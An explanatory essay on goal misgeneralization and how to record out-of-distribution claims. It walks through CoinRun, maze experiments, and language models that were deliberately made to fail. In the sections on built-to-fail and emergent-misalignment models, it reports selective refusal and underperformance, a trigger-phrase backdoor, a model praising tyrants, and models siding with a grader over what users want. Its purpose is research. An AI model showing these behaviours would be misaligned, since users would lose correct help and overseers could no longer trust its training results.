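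Another example doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher behaved correctly when given expressions with one or three unknowns. When given an expression with none, such as "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was. The reference training here is the prompt, and in all ten of its examples the model both asked questions and got information it needed.

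The definition is harder to apply when outsiders don't know what the developers rewarded. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. If so, the model learned the goal it was rewarded for, and the reward itself was wrong.

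### The record for CoinRun

| Field | CoinRun with a moved coin |
|---|---|
| Reference training | reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end |
| Transferred content | a skill (getting past obstacles and enemies) and a goal (getting the coin) |
| Size | unchanged, except that the coin is usually closer |
| Structure | the coin's position no longer depends on where the level ends |
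| Surface form | unchanged |
| Context | unchanged |
| Help given | none |
| Measure | how often the agent dies or gets stuck; how often it reaches the end without the coin |

The transferred content needs two entries because the skill carried over but the goal didn't. It also needs two measures, because a researcher who recorded only the points would see a low score and could easily conclude that the agent had trouble with the new levels.

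The four dimensions are less helpful. Moving the coin counts as a change in structure because it breaks the link between the coin and the wall, but it barely changes what the agent sees. Moving an obstacle the same distance would change the agent's view about as much and hardly affect its behavior. The coin's position matters because it separates two goals that coincided in training, and none of the eight fields records that.

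### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this kind of change formally. They start with a true goal, such as "reach the cheese", and a proxy goal, such as "reach the corner". They then sort levels into two kinds:

- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
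- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in the training distribution to β in the deployment distribution. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes, and C is 0.5. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of the training mazes and at most 1 point in the rest. A mouse that also takes the worst routes for the true goal, among all the best routes to the corner, then has these average losses:

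training loss ≤ α = 0.01

deployment loss > βC = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Real training stops when a policy is good enough. If training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can accept this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy and loses more than βC in deployment. They do not prove that training will find such a policy.

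The definition distinguishes shifts that separate these two goals from shifts that don't, which a general distance between distributions can't do. Painting the walls of 89% of the mazes blue could give the same total variation distance as moving the cheese, without separating the goals at all.

### Training on the worst cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training with minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score there:

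regret = best possible score − agent's score

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep presenting mazes with the cheese away from the corner, however rare they were at first. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse would have a regret above 0.5 on these mazes, which fails a tolerance of 0.01. By the second theorem, any policy within the tolerance against a perfect adversary will stay within it after any shift among the available levels.

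The experiments used small mazes. In each experiment, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried shares of zero and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
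| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys, even when there are more than enough | about 10% |

These shares suggest that the 2% share that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with a 1% share. The most advanced method could edit old levels to make new ones. When it also had the best possible score for every level, it worked in all three mazes at every share above zero.

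Nobody has that knowledge in a realistic task, so a practical version has to estimate the best possible score from the highest one the agent has reached in the level. In Keys and Chests, where an agent rarely reaches a high score by luck, this estimate was so poor that the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is still correct in the rare levels the adversary finds, and that developers can train on those levels. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maze, but for an assistant with access to a company's bank account, the rare cases may be the ones for which nobody has worked out the right reward.

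### A ninth field for rival rules

The claim record could include a ninth field, **rival rules**, for other rules that fit the training but would produce different behavior in the test. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues considered two rules the agent might have learned, running right and reaching the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable to distinguish between them.

| Rule | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin elsewhere | Wall the agent can pass through |
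|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | goes to the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Run right | goes to the end | goes to the end | passes through the wall |
| Reach the wall | goes to the end | goes to the end | stays at the wall |

The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and passed through it every time. So the test with the moved coin rules out the intended goal but leaves two other goals possible, and the test with the permeable wall rules out one of those.

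The main argument for the new field is that it states what a result is evidence for. If all the plausible rules produce the same behavior on a test, passing it is no evidence of which one the model learned, however unfamiliar the test looks. The same problem arises in tests that don't involve goals, such as the one the letter-string models passed, which didn't separate the rules at issue because a model could get the right answer with two operations in the wrong order. When the training distribution is known, the field can also give the share of training cases in which the rival rule would have failed, which is zero for "run right" in the original CoinRun.

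There are also good arguments against it. An unlimited number of rules fit any finite training set, so the list can never be complete. Researchers will name the rivals they have thought of, and readers may assume from a short list that there are no others. The other fields describe things that someone can look up, such as how many digits a number has, but a rival rule is a hypothesis about what a model might have learned, so two careful researchers could fill in the field very differently. The record also already has a field for transferred content, where a researcher could write "getting the coin, not running right".

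The objection about hypotheses is weaker than it seems, because we can usually tell what a rule would do in a given test even when we don't know whether the model learned it. For example, anyone can check that an agent following the rule "run right" would pass through the wall. Incompleteness is a real problem, but leaving the field out would hide it without fixing it.

The field for rival explanations therefore seems worth adding, and it is essential for claims about goals. For many tests of skill, the only serious rival is memorization, so a few words are enough to fill in the field. A researcher who has looked for rivals and found none should write "none identified" rather than the stronger "none".

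### Predicting goals from training history

If researchers could predict which rule a training history produces, they would need to guess less about rival rules. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions for agents that look for colored shapes in mazes. An agent might train first to reach a black diamond and then to reach a red cross. The researchers then put it in mazes with two objects, often with new colors or shapes, and counted how often it reached each one first. They trained 298 agents and tested them on 276 pairs of objects.

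Nothing in training had told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores calculated from some pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy.

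The agent's preferences generally depended more on shape than on color, and crosses mattered most. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

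So the reference training field should list the training stages in order. An entry like "black diamonds and red crosses" isn't enough, and an unordered list probably isn't enough for a language model either.

Brown and Young also built a simple model of the process. It represents an agent by a few hidden variables and, in each stage, adjusts them step by step in the direction that would have earned more reward. They report that it predicts preferences accurately, even after kinds of training it wasn't fitted to. The result is promising for mazes with two objects, but it is much harder to know whether a few variables could summarize a large language model's values.

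### Language models built to fail

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models to generalize badly. In the simplest case, they fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels, and after fine-tuning the model answered as each character about half the time.

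The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the names. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B.

A simplified model of the training explains why. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model answers as character i, rᵢ that character's average reward in training, and r̄ the average over all characters. Each wᵢ depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, which changes at the rate

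dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Training strengthens characters that do better than average and weakens the rest. The equation doesn't depend on how a character behaves outside the training questions, so training on A strengthens Alice, including her refusals on B.

In the claim record, the test on B counts as a change of surface form because only one label differs. A reader who saw only that entry would expect almost no effect. Listing the rival rules would be much more informative, because "answer every question" and "answer only if the label is A" agree on all the reinforcement learning data.

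Two larger versions are closer to problems that developers might face. In one, a model trained on any three of six groups of tasks learns to refuse the other three. This imitates a model that behaves well on tasks it recognizes as training and badly on everything else. In the other, the tasks are dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improves performance on them, but the model still underperforms on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixes the underperformance on those tasks but not on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest data would therefore always have a model that underperforms on the next year's tasks.

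The first is a failure of task coverage. The second is a change of temporal context, since the model's behavior depends on the date.

Because Barzdukas and colleagues put the failures in on purpose, the experiments don't measure how often such failures arise naturally. They do show that a model's training scores can improve while its performance collapses completely elsewhere, on questions it is able to answer.

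### Emergent misalignment as far transfer

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger case, with no reinforcement learning or built-in characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised tyrants, recommended dangerous activities or proposed that AI should rule over humans. The original model almost never did.

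| Fine-tuning | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | eight selected questions | 20% |
| Insecure code | a wider set of questions, fixed in advance | about 6% |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | selected questions without the trigger | under 0.1% |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | selected questions with the trigger | about 50% |

This looks like far transfer by almost any standard. The subject changes from programming to politics or personal advice, the answer changes from code to prose, and the task is unrelated to the fine-tuning examples. But the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how closely the test's format resembles that of the fine-tuning data. The model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format that resembled code. In a second experiment, a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations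 showed misalignment only when the questions were formatted like the fine-tuning data. A single rate for "misalignment outside the training domain" would hide this variation, just as a single effect size for far transfer hides similar variation in people.

The most useful control changed only the stated purpose. When the users in the fine-tuning data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same kind of code but hardly became misaligned. So what transferred can't just be the habit of writing insecure code. It seems to be something broader, perhaps a tendency to harm the user, which fits the original examples but not the ones for the class.

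Fine-tuning a model on insecure code creates a problem with the same form as goal misgeneralization. "Write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm people" both fit the data, and the fine-tuning didn't determine which of them the model would learn. It isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback, because the fine-tuning rewarded bad behavior.

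### Seeking reward and varied training

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two rules produce the same behavior on every task, so the second is unusually hard to rule out.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished seeking a high score from trying to do what users or developers want by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned models on invented documents saying that the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers another. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the documents need to describe both preferences. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code and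 then starts to use it, it might want a high score, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. If it also believes that users prefer a different style, its choice is much more informative about which motive it has.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Because these are versions of the same model, this is good evidence that the training made the model more likely to side with the grader, but it is weaker evidence about the exact motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. For example, a model that wanted developers to keep using it would also have a reason to please the grader. The entry under rival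 rules should therefore be "please the grader, for whatever reason".

More varied training, the obvious remedy judging by CoinRun, may make the problem worse here. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

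Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 episodes. If they all involve the same task, a habit that suits only that task gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific habit gets 10 chances, but "work out what the grader wants and do it" still gets 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly suggests that even a strategy that is very unlikely at the start can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

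This doesn't contradict the CoinRun results. Moving the coin helped because it created levels in which "run right" earned no reward. Adding tasks doesn't do this for "please the grader", because that rule is to do whatever earns reward. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a varied set of tasks with a correct grader can have many distinguishing levels for every narrow proxy and none for this one. The advice to train on more diverse data is therefore incomplete until someone says which proxy the diversity is meant to rule out.

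A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions had an unrelated trait that tended to go with high or low quality. The trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second. The paper describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, when each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the equation is

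change in share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.52 and the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.016, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23%. It would rise just as much whether mentioning the grader caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it. A trait that no answer displays can't spread this way.

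Better feedback wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature and rain, which they have measured, but not about sunshine, which they haven't. An honest system and one that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true can agree on everything the developers can check. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open how likely such a method is to succeed. It also doesn't cover methods that examine what happens inside a model, which is a reason to try them.

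### Whether it helps to speak of goals

A skeptic could accept all these experiments and still object to the word "goal". On this view, saying that the CoinRun agent "pursues the goal of running right" adds nothing to saying that it runs right, and may suggest wishes or plans that a small network doesn't have.

This is correct for some of the examples. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization so broadly that it covers an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They describe the classifier as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but saying that it relies on snow is shorter and just as informative.

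A goal is more useful when it predicts behavior in situations that look different. Brown and Young's agents had to take a different path through every maze, so no list of movements would have described their behavior. But 24 scores per agent, one for each object, predicted most of its choices across 276 pairs of objects, including pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores.

Langosco and colleagues calculated whether something acts like an agent by comparing two explanations of its path through a grid. Either an agent is heading for some square, or a "device" is following fixed reactions to what is directly in front of it. The table lists −log p, where p is the probability of the path under each explanation, so a lower value means a better explanation.

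| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The path to the old position is millions of times more probable under the first explanation, so "it is heading for the wrong square" is a more informative description than "it failed". However, the researchers generated these paths themselves to represent each type. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, as they point out, and nobody can do it for a language model yet.

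The distinction also affects what developers should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one component to predict the effects of its actions and another to judge how good those effects are. Better predictions will help a system that fails because it predicts poorly, but they will make a system with wrong judgments more effective at bringing about the wrong outcome. Someone who recorded both cases as "poor OOD performance" might choose a remedy that makes things worse.

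But the agent may not have a single goal. One part of the CoinRun agent chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward will follow. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions, however, sent the agent straight through the wall. So the two parts had learned different proxies, and "the agent's goal" describes only the proxy that controls its movements.

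The vocabulary for describing models may well change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the current language for describing language models is holding research back. He proposes speaking of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. A model could have many of these, active in different situations, which would fit the two-part CoinRun agent better than a single goal does. Betley judges such language by whether it helps people understand, predict and align models, and the word "goal" should meet the same standard. After one test with a moved coin, saying that the agent's goal is to run right does little more than summarize what happened. The claim became a useful hypothesis when it correctly predicted that the agent would run through the wall.
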